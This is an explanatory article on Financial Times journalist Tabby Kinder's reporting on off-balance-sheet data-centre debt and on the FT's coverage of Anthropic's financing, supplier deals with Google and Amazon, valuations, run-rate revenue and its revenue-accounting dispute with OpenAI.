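# Tabby Kinder and the Financial Times's reporting on Anthropic's financing and valuation

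## What Tabby Kinder has reported, and who wrote the FT's Anthropic stories

Tabby Kinder is a journalist at the Financial Times (FT), the London-based business newspaper. She reports on how technology companies raise money, including the debt that pays for artificial intelligence (AI) data centres. Anthropic is the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 with the stated aim of developing AI safely. It has needed very large sums to pay for compute, the industry's term for chips and data-centre capacity.

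The FT has broken several of the main stories about Anthropic's finances, but Kinder's colleagues wrote the ones with a known author. She has reported more generally on the borrowing that funds AI data centres. By 2026, similar borrowing was also paying for Anthropic's chips.

Kinder became the FT's tax and accounting correspondent in July 2019 and its Asia financial correspondent in September 2020, according to *FT names Kinder its Asia financial correspondent* (Roush, 2020). She had previously covered professional services for The Times and hedge funds for Financial News, and had been a news editor at The Lawyer. By about November 2025 she was the FT's US west coast financial editor. The paper gave her that title in its podcast episode *What's the deal with OpenAI's deals?*, in which she and George Hammond, its venture capital correspondent, discussed how a heavily loss-making company could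 pay for $1.4tn of computing contracts. It is unclear whether she still holds the post. In a job advertisement carried by Talking Biz News (2022), the FT said it expected its incoming west coast financial editor to break stories "on the intersection of tech and finance".

### From $11bn to $120bn

In November 2024 Kinder reported that CoreWeave, Crusoe and similar cloud companies had borrowed more than $11bn. These firms, known in the industry as neoclouds, buy AI chips, install them in data centres and rent out the capacity. Their lenders took the Nvidia chips as security, which is unusual because a chip loses value whenever a better one comes out. Neocloud contracts typically run for three to five years, according to the Khaleej Times. That length suits a big technology company that wants capacity quickly, but it suits a lender less well, because if the loan outlasts the contract, repayment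 depends on someone signing another.

Thirteen months later Kinder reported that technology groups had moved about $120bn of data-centre spending off their balance sheets, so the borrowing that paid for their projects did not appear as their own debt. Oracle accounted for $66bn, Meta for $30bn, Elon Musk's xAI for $20bn and CoreWeave for $2.6bn. The money came from investment firms such as Pimco, BlackRock, Apollo and Blue Owl Capital and from banks such as JPMorgan. A senior executive at one of the financing institutions told the FT, "Eighteen months ago this would have been unfathomable", as quoted in Catenaa's *Tech Companies Moved Over $120Bn Data Centre Debt Off Books* (2025).

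The four company figures add up to $118.6bn, slightly short of the $120bn in the FT's headline. The deal terms in Fudzilla's *Big Tech hiding AI debt* (2025), the fullest retelling outside the FT's paywall, suggest why. Oracle's $66bn matches the loans on its sites: $10bn for one in Abilene, Texas, $38bn for a pair in Texas and Wisconsin, and $18bn for one in New Mexico. But investors put about $13bn into Abilene in total, and the extra $3bn takes the overall figure past $120bn. So the total includes some shareholders' money, although the FT's headline described it all as debt. Meta's $30bn also included $3bn of equity from Blue Owl, and xAI planned to borrow at most $12.5bn of its $20bn. On these numbers, the debt alone was about $108bn, and xAI was still raising its $20bn when the story ran.

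Bloomberg reported the practice before Kinder did. *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025), published on 31 October, noted that half of the $60bn Meta had just secured would never appear as its debt. Kinder added a total across companies and named the lenders.

The 2024 loans went to cloud companies rather than to Anthropic, and Fudzilla's account of the 2025 analysis does not mention Anthropic. It does mention Google and Amazon, which finance and supply Anthropic, but only as exceptions, because they and Microsoft were still paying for construction out of cash and had not disclosed significant borrowing of this sort.

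### How a special-purpose vehicle works

The $120bn was arranged through special-purpose vehicles (SPVs). An SPV is a separate company that borrows money and owns an asset, such as a data centre or chips, which another company leases. Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana was the largest single-site example in Kinder's count.

Meta and Blue Owl created a vehicle called Beignet. Blue Owl took 80% of the project and Meta 20%, as Fortune (2025) reported. The vehicle then borrowed about $27bn from Pimco, BlackRock, Apollo and others, on top of Blue Owl's $3bn of equity. It uses the money to build the data centre, which Meta rents, and the rent services the loans. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes this as a common pattern, in which outside sponsors supply the equity, private lenders supply the debt, and the technology company keeps a minority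 stake.

The $27bn isn't counted as Meta's debt. A company generally has to include in its accounts any entity it controls, but Meta owns a fifth of this one and leaves it out. Meta still owes rent, and a long lease would normally count as a liability. But Meta signed for only four years at a time, which lets it treat the rent as an operating cost, according to the Khaleej Times article.

Because a four-year lease is weak security for a $27bn loan, Meta also gave investors a "residual value guarantee", under which it must pay them if it doesn't renew the lease and the data centre has by then fallen below an agreed value. S&P rated the bonds A+ because of Meta's backing, but they yielded 6.58% at issue, a rate closer to that of junk bonds. City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* put the extra cost of financing the project this way at roughly $6.5bn. In return,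 Meta kept its borrowing capacity, and within weeks it raised another $30bn in the ordinary bond market.

So if Meta walks away, it bears much of the loss itself. Oracle's deals work differently. Blue Owl and the developer Crusoe set up a joint SPV for the Abilene site, which borrowed about $10bn from JPMorgan, and Oracle's 17-year lease is meant to repay the loan. Oracle built its plans for the site around OpenAI, but it would still owe the rent if OpenAI stopped paying. If Oracle stopped paying too, JPMorgan could take the land and the data centre but would have no claim on Blue Owl or Crusoe, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025), a syndicated FT story. If the site then sold for $8bn, for example, the SPV's owners would lose their $3bn and the bank would be $2bn short, before counting anything the SPV could recover from Oracle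 under the lease.

All of this depends on OpenAI's business, but OpenAI had very little debt of its own. A senior executive there told the FT that the strategy was to use "other people's balance sheets".

Defenders of SPVs consider them ordinary. Investment Officer reported the argument that technology companies are now adopting "the same financial discipline" as infrastructure and utility companies, which have long borrowed against particular projects. The accounting is legal, and companies disclose it. Matthew Mish, head of credit strategy at UBS, told the FT that most investors are glad to end up exposed to a hyperscaler, one of the giant cloud operators, because those companies have such strong finances.

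If lenders feel safe because Meta will pay in the end, the debt is Meta's in every sense except accounting. Mish came close to saying this when he said the vehicles add to what the technology companies owe, so their credit is weaker than current models imply.

In the Khaleej Times article, Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia University, said he had thought the off-balance-sheet problem was solved after earlier booms, and compared its return to "Groundhog Day". Kinder's analysis also raised the risk of contagion. Many of the vehicles rely on the same few tenants, so trouble at one tenant could hit several private lenders at once. These lenders publish little about what they hold. Some have begun to pool AI loans and sell slices to other investors, although two bankers put such deals in the single-digit billions of dollars.

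The worry about contagion is better founded than the charge of concealment. Analysts have found much of the "hidden" borrowing in the companies' own disclosures. By Moody's count, reported by Fortune (2026), five companies had $662bn of data-centre leases that had not yet begun and so were not on their balance sheets. Later in 2026, Nikkei's *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* put all the off-balance-sheet debt of the same five companies at $1.65tn, partly by estimate, against about $1.35tn on their books. Neither figure shows that Kinder's total was too low. She counted money going into SPVs, whereas Moody's counted future rent, most of which will reach the balance sheet as the leases start. But outsiders cannot easily learn from a technology company's accounts which funds, insurers or banks would take any losses.

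### Who wrote the Anthropic stories

The FT's main reports on Anthropic's finances carry other names.

| Date | Subject | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google's stake in Anthropic | Kadhim Shubber and Richard Waters |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's hiring of lawyers for an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares to the public | George Hammond |
| May 2026 | Terms of a new funding round | George Hammond |
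| August 2026 | Financing of Google's chips for Anthropic | Ryan McMorrow |

This roughly follows how the FT divides its work. Waters ran the San Francisco bureau from 2002 until the reorganisation described in *FT expands its San Francisco operation* (Roush, 2024). Hammond was already covering venture capital there, and he kept covering both that and AI when he became deputy bureau chief for the West Coast in April 2026 (Roush, 2026, *FT taps Hammond as West Coast deputy bureau chief*). A start-up's funding round is venture capital, so it would naturally go to him.

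Ars Technica, the Australian Financial Review and other outlets republish FT articles, but no copy of an Anthropic story has been found with Kinder's name on it. The record is incomplete, because the FT's originals are behind a paywall, its reporters often share bylines, and other outlets can drop a byline when they reprint a story. The Irish Times's copy of the story on OpenAI's partners, a subject Kinder covers, names no author. She may well have contributed to an Anthropic story, but there is no evidence to credit her with one.

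McMorrow's report comes closest to the subjects Kinder covers, since it concerns a vehicle that borrows to buy chips. Hutcheson (2026) later used the financing of Anthropic's compute as an example in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, to argue that money is unlikely to be the first constraint on the growth of frontier computing.

### Reading the numbers

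Two measures that recur in this coverage are easy to misread. The first is valuation. A pre-money valuation is what investors agree a company is worth before their new money goes in, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the sum raised. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65bn at a post-money valuation of $965bn (*Anthropic Raises $65 Billion Series H Round at $965 Billion Valuation*). The pre-money valuation was therefore $900bn, and a newspaper could correctly report either figure for the same deal. The new investors' $65bn bought about 6.7% of the company.

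Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, often from a single month, scaled up to a year. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its run-rate had passed $47bn. If that figure was based on one month, revenue that month was about $3.9bn. The European's *Claude maker Anthropic valued at nearly $1tn after record AI funding round* cautioned that run-rate is not the same as audited sales for a full year. The difference is large for a fast-growing company. If its revenue rose by 10% every month, it would have earned only about 62% of its run-rate over the past twelve months.

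On 18 January 2026 the FT reported that the venture capital firm Sequoia planned to join a funding round in which Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment group Coatue would each put $1.5bn into Anthropic. The company hoped to raise at least $25bn. PYMNTS's *Sequoia Wants In on Anthropic’s $25 Billion Funding Round* noted that the FT's sources were people familiar with the matter. Such sources may know a deal well and still be describing a plan, because terms can change until everyone signs. They may also gain from talking up the price, and readers who don't know who they are can't judge whether they do.

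A company filing is a document that a business submits to a regulator, and the business is legally responsible for false statements in it. Auditors check the annual accounts in it. However, filings arrive late, and private companies in the United States have to publish very little about their finances, so for most of Anthropic's history outsiders had to rely on press reports and the company's own announcements. An announcement is generally more reliable than a leak but less reliable than a filing. Anthropic announced the $47bn figure itself, but it was not audited.

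Unlike the Sequoia report, Kinder's $120bn figure is the FT's own sum of separate deals, several of which the companies or their lenders had already made public. A reader with the list can redo the sum and see where equity was included with the debt.

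## Google and Amazon as Anthropic's investors, suppliers and guarantors

In February 2023 Kadhim Shubber and Richard Waters reported in the FT that Google had invested about $300mn in Anthropic through its cloud division in late 2022, for a stake of roughly 10%. Three people familiar with the terms told the paper that Anthropic had to spend the money on computing from that division. Anthropic had raised more than $700mn before then, $500mn of it from Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto hedge fund, which was bankrupt by the time the story ran.

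Critics call such deals circular, and this one is small enough to trace in full. Google pays Anthropic $300mn and receives shares. Anthropic pays the $300mn back to Google Cloud as it trains its models, and Google records the payments as revenue. Anthropic has then exchanged a tenth of itself for computing priced at $300mn, and Google has its cash back. But Google has also had to run the servers, which it could have rented to someone else. If providing the computing cost Google $180mn, for example, then it really paid $180mn for the shares.

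The revenue in such a deal is real, because Google delivers a service for it, but it is poor evidence of demand, because the customer is spending the seller's money. The condition may not have constrained Anthropic much, because it probably needed more than $300mn of computing anyway and could spend other investors' money on salaries.

The FT's figures of $300mn for 10% imply that Anthropic was worth $3bn after Google's investment. But Mollman (2023), in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, also cites a New York Times report that the deal could value Anthropic at roughly $5bn, in which case $300mn would buy 6%. The published figures do not show which valuation is more accurate.

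### What Google and Amazon have paid, and what they have promised

Amazon promised to invest up to $4bn in Anthropic in September 2023, and Google agreed to invest up to $2bn more the following month. Amazon added $4bn in November 2024, bringing its total to $8bn, the figure the investment firm InterCapital gives for Amazon's investment before 2026.

The sums grew much larger in April 2026, when Amazon said it would invest $5bn, with up to $20bn to follow. Days later Google committed $10bn in cash, with up to $30bn to follow, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*. Only $15bn of the combined $65bn came without further conditions, though headlines gave the full totals of $25bn and $40bn. Anthropic agreed in turn to spend $100bn with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, and the Google deal brought it another 5 gigawatts.

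Anthropic set out the conditions six months later in the prospectus for its IPO. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes them in detail. Google's further investment depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and on the terms of certain computing contracts with other companies. Amazon makes its further investment $5bn at a time, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity.

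| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Most it might invest, as announced in April 2026 | $40bn | $25bn |
| First payment | $10bn | $5bn |
| Still conditional in the October 2026 prospectus | $20bn | $15bn |
| Stake just after the IPO | 13.4% | 14.6% |
| Least Anthropic must spend with it | $121.3bn by July 2033 | $110bn by April 2036 |

The first three rows do not add up, because both companies seem to have paid in more between April and October. Amazon's quarterly report lists $18bn invested, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That fits the earlier $8bn plus $5bn in April and another $5bn since. The amount Google had still promised to invest had fallen by $10bn, probably because it had also paid in more.

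In November Google also used an option to buy $10bn of shares at the IPO price. Any such purchase reduces the remaining financing Google has promised by the same amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). That left about $10bn of the promised financing.

Anthropic can get this money most easily when it least needs it, because Google can defer payment if revenue falls short of the targets. Anthropic would still owe Google its minimum spending. Anthropic reports that it has historically beaten the targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company blacked out the targets in the contracts it filed, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are.

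Most of Amazon's gains have come from its earliest investments. It holds convertible notes with $6.2bn of principal, which are loans it can exchange for shares at about $3.37 each. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that those shares would be worth $152.8bn at the IPO price of $83. An ownership cap stops Amazon from converting all the notes at once. Without the cap, its stake would be 23.6%, although strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

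### How outside lenders pay for the chips

Google's own investments cover only a small part of what Anthropic's computing costs. In August 2026, McMorrow's *Inside Google's $200bn Wall Street finance machine for Anthropic* described how Google was arranging outside financing to supply Anthropic with more than $150bn of chips. These are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google has developed with the chip company Broadcom since 2016 and until recently kept mostly for its own data centres. The contracts total about $200bn, roughly four-fifths of it for the chips.

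None of the companies wanted tens of billions of dollars of chips on its balance sheet, so Morgan Stanley helped arrange a special purpose vehicle, of the kind Kinder had counted in 2025, to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. "This is each of us putting our balance sheet to work," a Google executive told the FT.

Hutcheson traced the terms of the first of these deals, which came to about $35bn. Funds managed by Apollo, along with Blackstone and several banks, agreed to lend $34.5bn to a company called AI XPV Platform. The company borrows in about 16 stages as the racks of chips arrive, leases each rack to Anthropic for five years, and repays the loans from the rent. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold.

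Broadcom's promise protects only the senior lenders, who put up $30bn and have first claim on any money. The junior lenders, who put up the other $4.5bn, depend on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the chips. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while it still owed the whole sum, and the racks sold for $15bn. The senior lenders would take all of that, Broadcom would pay them the missing $15bn, and the junior lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32bn, Broadcom would owe nothing and the junior lenders would recover $2bn. If the racks were worthless, Broadcom would pay a reported maximum of $29bn.

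Most of the senior debt, $24bn, pays 5.75% interest, while the junior debt pays 8.5%. On $24bn, that gap is worth $660mn a year. Hutcheson points out that Broadcom's support can't explain the whole gap, because the senior lenders are also repaid first.

The chips also need buildings with a large power supply. Fluidstack, a company that operates AI data centres, rents these from developers, some of them former crypto miners, and provides the space to Anthropic. Hutcheson found about $15.2bn of construction debt across five sites. Google supports these projects by guaranteeing the leases, so if Fluidstack stops paying the rent, Google covers some or all of the loss. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In exchange, it received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. Lenders to Lake Mariner still wanted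 7.75% interest, so they evidently saw some remaining risk, perhaps in the construction.

Dina (2026) reports in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* that Google's guarantees grew from $6.5bn at the end of September 2025 to as much as $44bn nine months later, and explains them as a way for Google to compete with Nvidia in selling chips. Google carries the guarantees on its balance sheet at $815mn, less than 2% of the maximum. This is legitimate accounting, because $44bn is what Google would owe if every lease failed, while $815mn is an estimate of what the guarantees are worth today.

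That estimate could prove too low, because Google faces the same contagion risk as the private lenders in Kinder's analysis. Many of the buildings are meant for Anthropic, so several guarantees could fall due together if Anthropic cut back sharply. Google could limit its losses by moving into the buildings and using the chips itself. McMorrow reported that Google had guaranteed sites with 2.4 gigawatts of power and had agreed to sell 4.5 gigawatts of TPUs, so the $44bn will probably grow.

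In October 2026, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley began selling other banks a share in a larger chip loan, $60bn of debt for the chips that Anthropic had ordered for 2027. 中新经纬's *600亿美元，AI最大芯片融资曝光，华尔街银团豪赌* (2026), a Chinese account of the FT's story, divides the debt into about $42bn of senior loans backed by Broadcom and $18bn of junior debt without that backing. The unbacked share rose from 13% in the first deal to 30% in this one. If lenders take up the unbacked debt, that would be better evidence of their faith in Anthropic than anything in the first deal. Blackstone had committed to about half of the junior debt, but the banks had yet to offer the rest, and investors had lately been charging AI borrowers more.

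Broadcom has also agreed to finance Anthropic directly, also for $42bn. Under an agreement that Rijo found among the filed contracts, Anthropic can pay Broadcom's chip rent in notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $10bn of rent this way and left the debt outstanding for five years, it would owe about $15.6bn.

### Circular money or vendor financing

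Axios wrote of the April investments, "The AI financing circle keeps circling." The complaint is that the suppliers fund Anthropic, Anthropic pays the suppliers, and both then report growth that no outside customer has paid for. The defence is that this is vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to, invests in or guarantees a customer so that the customer can buy from it. McMorrow's story compares the chip vehicle to the way Boeing and GE have long helped airlines buy aircraft and engines.

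The complaint fits the 2023 deal well but the 2026 deals less well, because the investments are now much smaller than the bills. If Google invested the full $40bn and Anthropic spent all of it on Google's cloud, that would cover a third of the $121.3bn minimum. Amazon's $25bn would cover less than a quarter of what Anthropic owes Amazon. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

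Customers have been paying a growing share of Anthropic's compute costs. Zinner reports from the prospectus that compute and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, they cost 55% of revenue. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts second-quarter compute at $5.6bn against revenue of $11.6bn, or 48%. Together with the half-year figure, that implies a fall from roughly 70% in the first quarter.

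Anthropic had also kept most of what investors gave it. It had raised $141bn and still had $131bn, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9bn. If Anthropic were merely handing its suppliers' money back to them, it would not have so much left.

Some of Anthropic's revenue passes through its suppliers. According to EconoTimes, cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy Claude through companies such as Amazon, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon is still an outside customer, so the difference is mostly in who collects the payment. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Claude for their own use, and the 48% figure doesn't show how much of the money was theirs. Cash flow may also become a less useful check, because any chip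 rent that Anthropic pays in notes won't reduce its cash.

The complaint applies more to the suppliers' profits than to their sales. Amazon recorded a pretax gain of $9.5bn on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, and a year later it gave the absence of that gain as the main reason for its lower profits, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts the gain for the first quarter of 2026 at $16.8bn. Such gains involve no cash. They arise when Anthropic's estimated value rises, and they can turn into losses if it falls.

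Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious problem for the defence. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage", and it can leave them early only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract. The cost ratio fell in large part because these bills stayed fixed while revenue multiplied. If revenue dropped by 30% and the bills did not change, the ratio would rise from 55% to 79%.

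Estimates of the total vary, mainly because they include different contracts. Forlini gave $542bn to $567bn in October and Mowshowitz roughly $800bn, both from the same document. Anthropic then reported $895.4bn of purchase commitments and leases in an amended filing on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). EconoTimes noted that $213.8bn of this is subject to cancellation rights or unmet conditions. For example, from early 2027 Anthropic can give 90 days' notice to end its contracts with SpaceX, which are worth up to $120.5bn.

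That still leaves about $680bn, or ten years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Some of the contracts run for up to 20 years, so Anthropic does not need the money soon, but it does need to stay large for a long time. As of June, its customers had contracted for only about $10.8bn of future revenue, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

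Anthropic's computing commitments are a bet on future demand, but up to the autumn of 2026 it had lost money by committing to too little. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567mn, which it attributed mainly to a $2bn non-cash charge for matching donations and $5bn of computing bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. It might have made a profit if it had reserved more capacity in advance.

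Hutcheson's case study partly supports the defence. Lenders arranged much of the first $50bn of debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, some of them without a guarantee. This shows that professional investors judged the risk acceptable, but not that they were right, because Anthropic had only just begun to receive the chips.

The comparison with aircraft also has limits. An airliner flies for decades, and if one airline fails, another can lease it. AI chips lose value within a few years, and TPUs have had few users outside Google, so Google might be the only serious buyer for any that a lender repossessed. Boeing and GE also don't usually own a large part of the airline or run a competing one. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from what it orders.

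The evidence therefore weighs against the claim that Anthropic's growth is an illusion created by its suppliers' money. However, the deals have concentrated the risk. At the IPO price, Google's shares in Anthropic were worth about $147bn. Google was also counting on at least $121.3bn of cloud spending from Anthropic and had guaranteed up to $44bn of rent, largely to house chips for the company. A lasting fall in demand for Claude would hurt Google on all three at once.

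## Anthropic's valuations and revenue, from $61.5bn to the stock market

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5bn in March 2025 and at $1.5tn when its shares began trading in November 2026. Its run-rate revenue grew even faster, so each group of investors paid a lower multiple of that revenue than the group before it.

| | Raised | Post-money valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ run-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
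| March 2025 | $3.5bn | $61.5bn | $1bn | 62 |
| September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | $5bn | 37 |
| February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | $14bn | 27 |
| May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | $47bn | 21 |
| November 2026 (IPO) | $81bn | $1.5tn | $81bn | 19 |

The run-rates are Anthropic's own figures. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, gives those for February and May 2026, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) takes the latest from a November filing. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the March 2025 round, and the investment firm ICONIQ led the September round. By February 2026 the lead investors were the sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment group Coatue, both of which the FT had named in January.

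The ratio of 62 for March 2025 is too high because it uses revenue of $1bn, a figure that dates from the end of 2024, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Revenue was already well above that by March. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports $1,163mn for the first half of 2025 and $787mn for the second quarter, which leaves $376mn for the first quarter. Annualised, that would be $1.5bn, for a ratio of 41.

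The rise in valuation also overstates early investors' gains, because each post-money figure includes the cash just raised. Anthropic's valuation rose 24-fold between March 2025 and the IPO, but a share bought in March 2025 had risen at most 18-fold once the new money at each step is subtracted.

### What the ratio leaves out

Anthropic was growing so fast that its revenue over the previous year was far below its run-rate. Investors valued it at 83 times the revenue of its last four full quarters in February 2026 and at 108 times in May, although the multiple of run-rate fell between the two rounds. At the IPO price, the multiple of four-quarter revenue was 43, still more than twice the multiple of run-rate.

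The run-rates are consistent with the prospectus, and seem to have been roughly a month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Before the prospectus appeared, Augment warned that companies define run-rate differently, and that some annualise bookings, meaning orders, instead of revenue. But $47bn a year is $3.9bn a month, and Anthropic's monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026 averaged just under that. The FT reported a run-rate of $30bn at the end of March, or $2.5bn a month. Subtracting that from first-quarter revenue of $4.7bn leaves about $1.1bn each for January and February, close to the $14bn annual rate that Anthropic announced in February.

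The ratio also doesn't account for growth, which probably explains most of the price. The price an investor paid in May 2026 was 21 times run-rate revenue at the time, but only 12 times run-rate revenue at the end of October. An ordinary software company would have taken many years to grow that much.

Growth was slowing by the time the public could buy shares. Revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the third quarter was also the first to add less revenue, in dollars, than the quarter before it. Lower prices and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600mn. Sales picked up in October, when the $81bn run-rate implies revenue of nearly $6.8bn, compared with a monthly average of less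 than $5.7bn over the summer.

Much of the growth came from existing customers. Rijo reports that net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Those customers can't increase their spending ninefold every year, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all", as quoted in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

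The ratio also leaves out costs, and the headline loss is a poor measure of them. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7bn for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3bn. About $72.4bn of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Anthropic counts the notes as a liability, which grows as the shares their holders can claim become more valuable. Accounting rules treat this increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. The loss was large mainly because Anthropic's valuation had risen quickly.

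Anthropic's preferred measure excludes those revaluations and several other charges. On that basis, the company made an operating profit of $1.62bn in the half-year, or 10% of revenue (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). This measure is too generous because it also excludes $2.2bn of pay in shares, which dilutes existing shareholders' stakes.

The adjusted margin was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second. If Anthropic earned 15% on a full year of sales at October's rate, its adjusted profit would be about $12bn. The IPO price valued Anthropic at more than 120 times that, which made sense only to investors who expected sales or margins to grow much more.

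### How the FT's advance reports compare with the results

The FT's reports before the 2026 rounds gave the right valuations but understated the amounts raised. In January it reported that Anthropic hoped to raise at least $25bn at a valuation of $350bn. In February the company announced that it had raised $30bn at a valuation of $380bn, which includes the new money. Without that money, the valuation was $350bn.

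The same thing happened in May, on a larger scale. Hammond reported a plan to raise $30bn at a pre-money valuation of $900bn. Anthropic got that valuation but raised $65bn, more than double the reported sum. The larger sale diluted existing shareholders more, giving the buyers 6.7% of the company instead of 3.2%.

A likely explanation is that Anthropic agreed a price with its main investors early and then let more investors in. If so, readers can trust a leaked price more than a leaked total. A less flattering possibility is that the leak helped set the price. Once the FT had published the $900bn figure, Anthropic would have found it awkward to accept less, and an investor hoping to pay less would have known that others were willing to pay that much.

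Amazon's quarterly report provides independent evidence that the May price was real. According to the report, as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by about $50.5bn to reflect prices in Anthropic's funding rounds.

In December 2025 the FT reported that Anthropic could float as soon as 2026. This also proved correct, but the words "as soon as" meant that a flotation in 2027 would not have contradicted it. The story's report that Anthropic had hired lawyers for an IPO was better evidence, because it described something that had already happened.

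Searches outside the FT's paywall found no advance report from the paper on the $61.5bn or $183bn rounds, so its record on Anthropic's fundraising covers only two rounds, both in a rising market. Nobody has yet been able to test how accurate such leaks are when investors are pulling back. Other advance figures from this period were also too low. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* cited projections of $10.9bn in revenue and $559mn in operating profit for the second quarter of 2026, but the prospectus showed $11.6bn and $974mn.

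### The dispute over gross revenue

In April 2026 the FT reported that OpenAI's new chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had accused Anthropic, in a note to staff, of overstating its revenue "by roughly $8 billion". The Irish Times republished the story as *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts*. Dresser objected that Anthropic counted the share of sales that Amazon and Google keep when they sell Claude through their clouds. A person close to Anthropic replied that the company was the "principal" in these sales and that the cloud companies were only its distribution channel.

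Suppose a hospital buys $1,000 of Claude through Amazon, which keeps $150. Anthropic can record the full $1,000 as revenue (gross) or only the $850 it receives (net).

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000 | $850 |
| Amazon's share, booked as an expense | $150 | none |
| Cost of computing | $300 | $300 |
| Profit | $550 | $550 |

The profit is the same, but the gross method makes the business look larger and its margin look smaller, at 55% instead of 65%. It also lowers the ratio of valuation to revenue in the first table, because the same valuation is divided by more revenue.

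Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that US accounting rules allow either method, depending on the seller's role. A principal controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, so it books the whole sale, while an agent arranges a sale for someone else and books only its share. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

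The charge mattered in April because the two companies' revenues were close. Anthropic's run-rate was $30bn at the end of March, and OpenAI's had been $25bn in February. Subtracting $8bn from Anthropic's figure would have put it below OpenAI's.

However, $8bn looks too high. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), a source familiar with Anthropic's finances said that net booking would reduce its revenue by only 6% to 10%, or $1.8bn to $3bn of the $30bn. Both sides had an interest in the answer, but the prospectus offers a way to check their figures. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If the proportion was similar in March, and if Dresser's $8bn referred to the run-rate, Amazon and Google would have been keeping about 56% of every sale they handled. The source's range implies 13% to 21%, which is much more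 plausible for a distributor that did not build the product.

Even if Dresser was right, Anthropic was still cheaper than OpenAI relative to its revenue. In April, Anthropic's most recent valuation was about 13 times its run-rate, or 17 times after Dresser's $8bn correction, while OpenAI's was 34 times. One investor in both companies told the FT that OpenAI's price had become harder to justify given how much cheaper Anthropic was. A month later, investors were offering to value Anthropic at $900bn.

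The prospectus confirmed that Anthropic books its cloud-marketplace sales gross, as Cape Fear Advisors reported. An auditor has therefore accepted this method in the company's annual accounts up to 2025. That acceptance does not prove that OpenAI's more conservative approach is wrong, and the two companies' revenue still can't be compared directly. OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, so it has not had to publish a prospectus.

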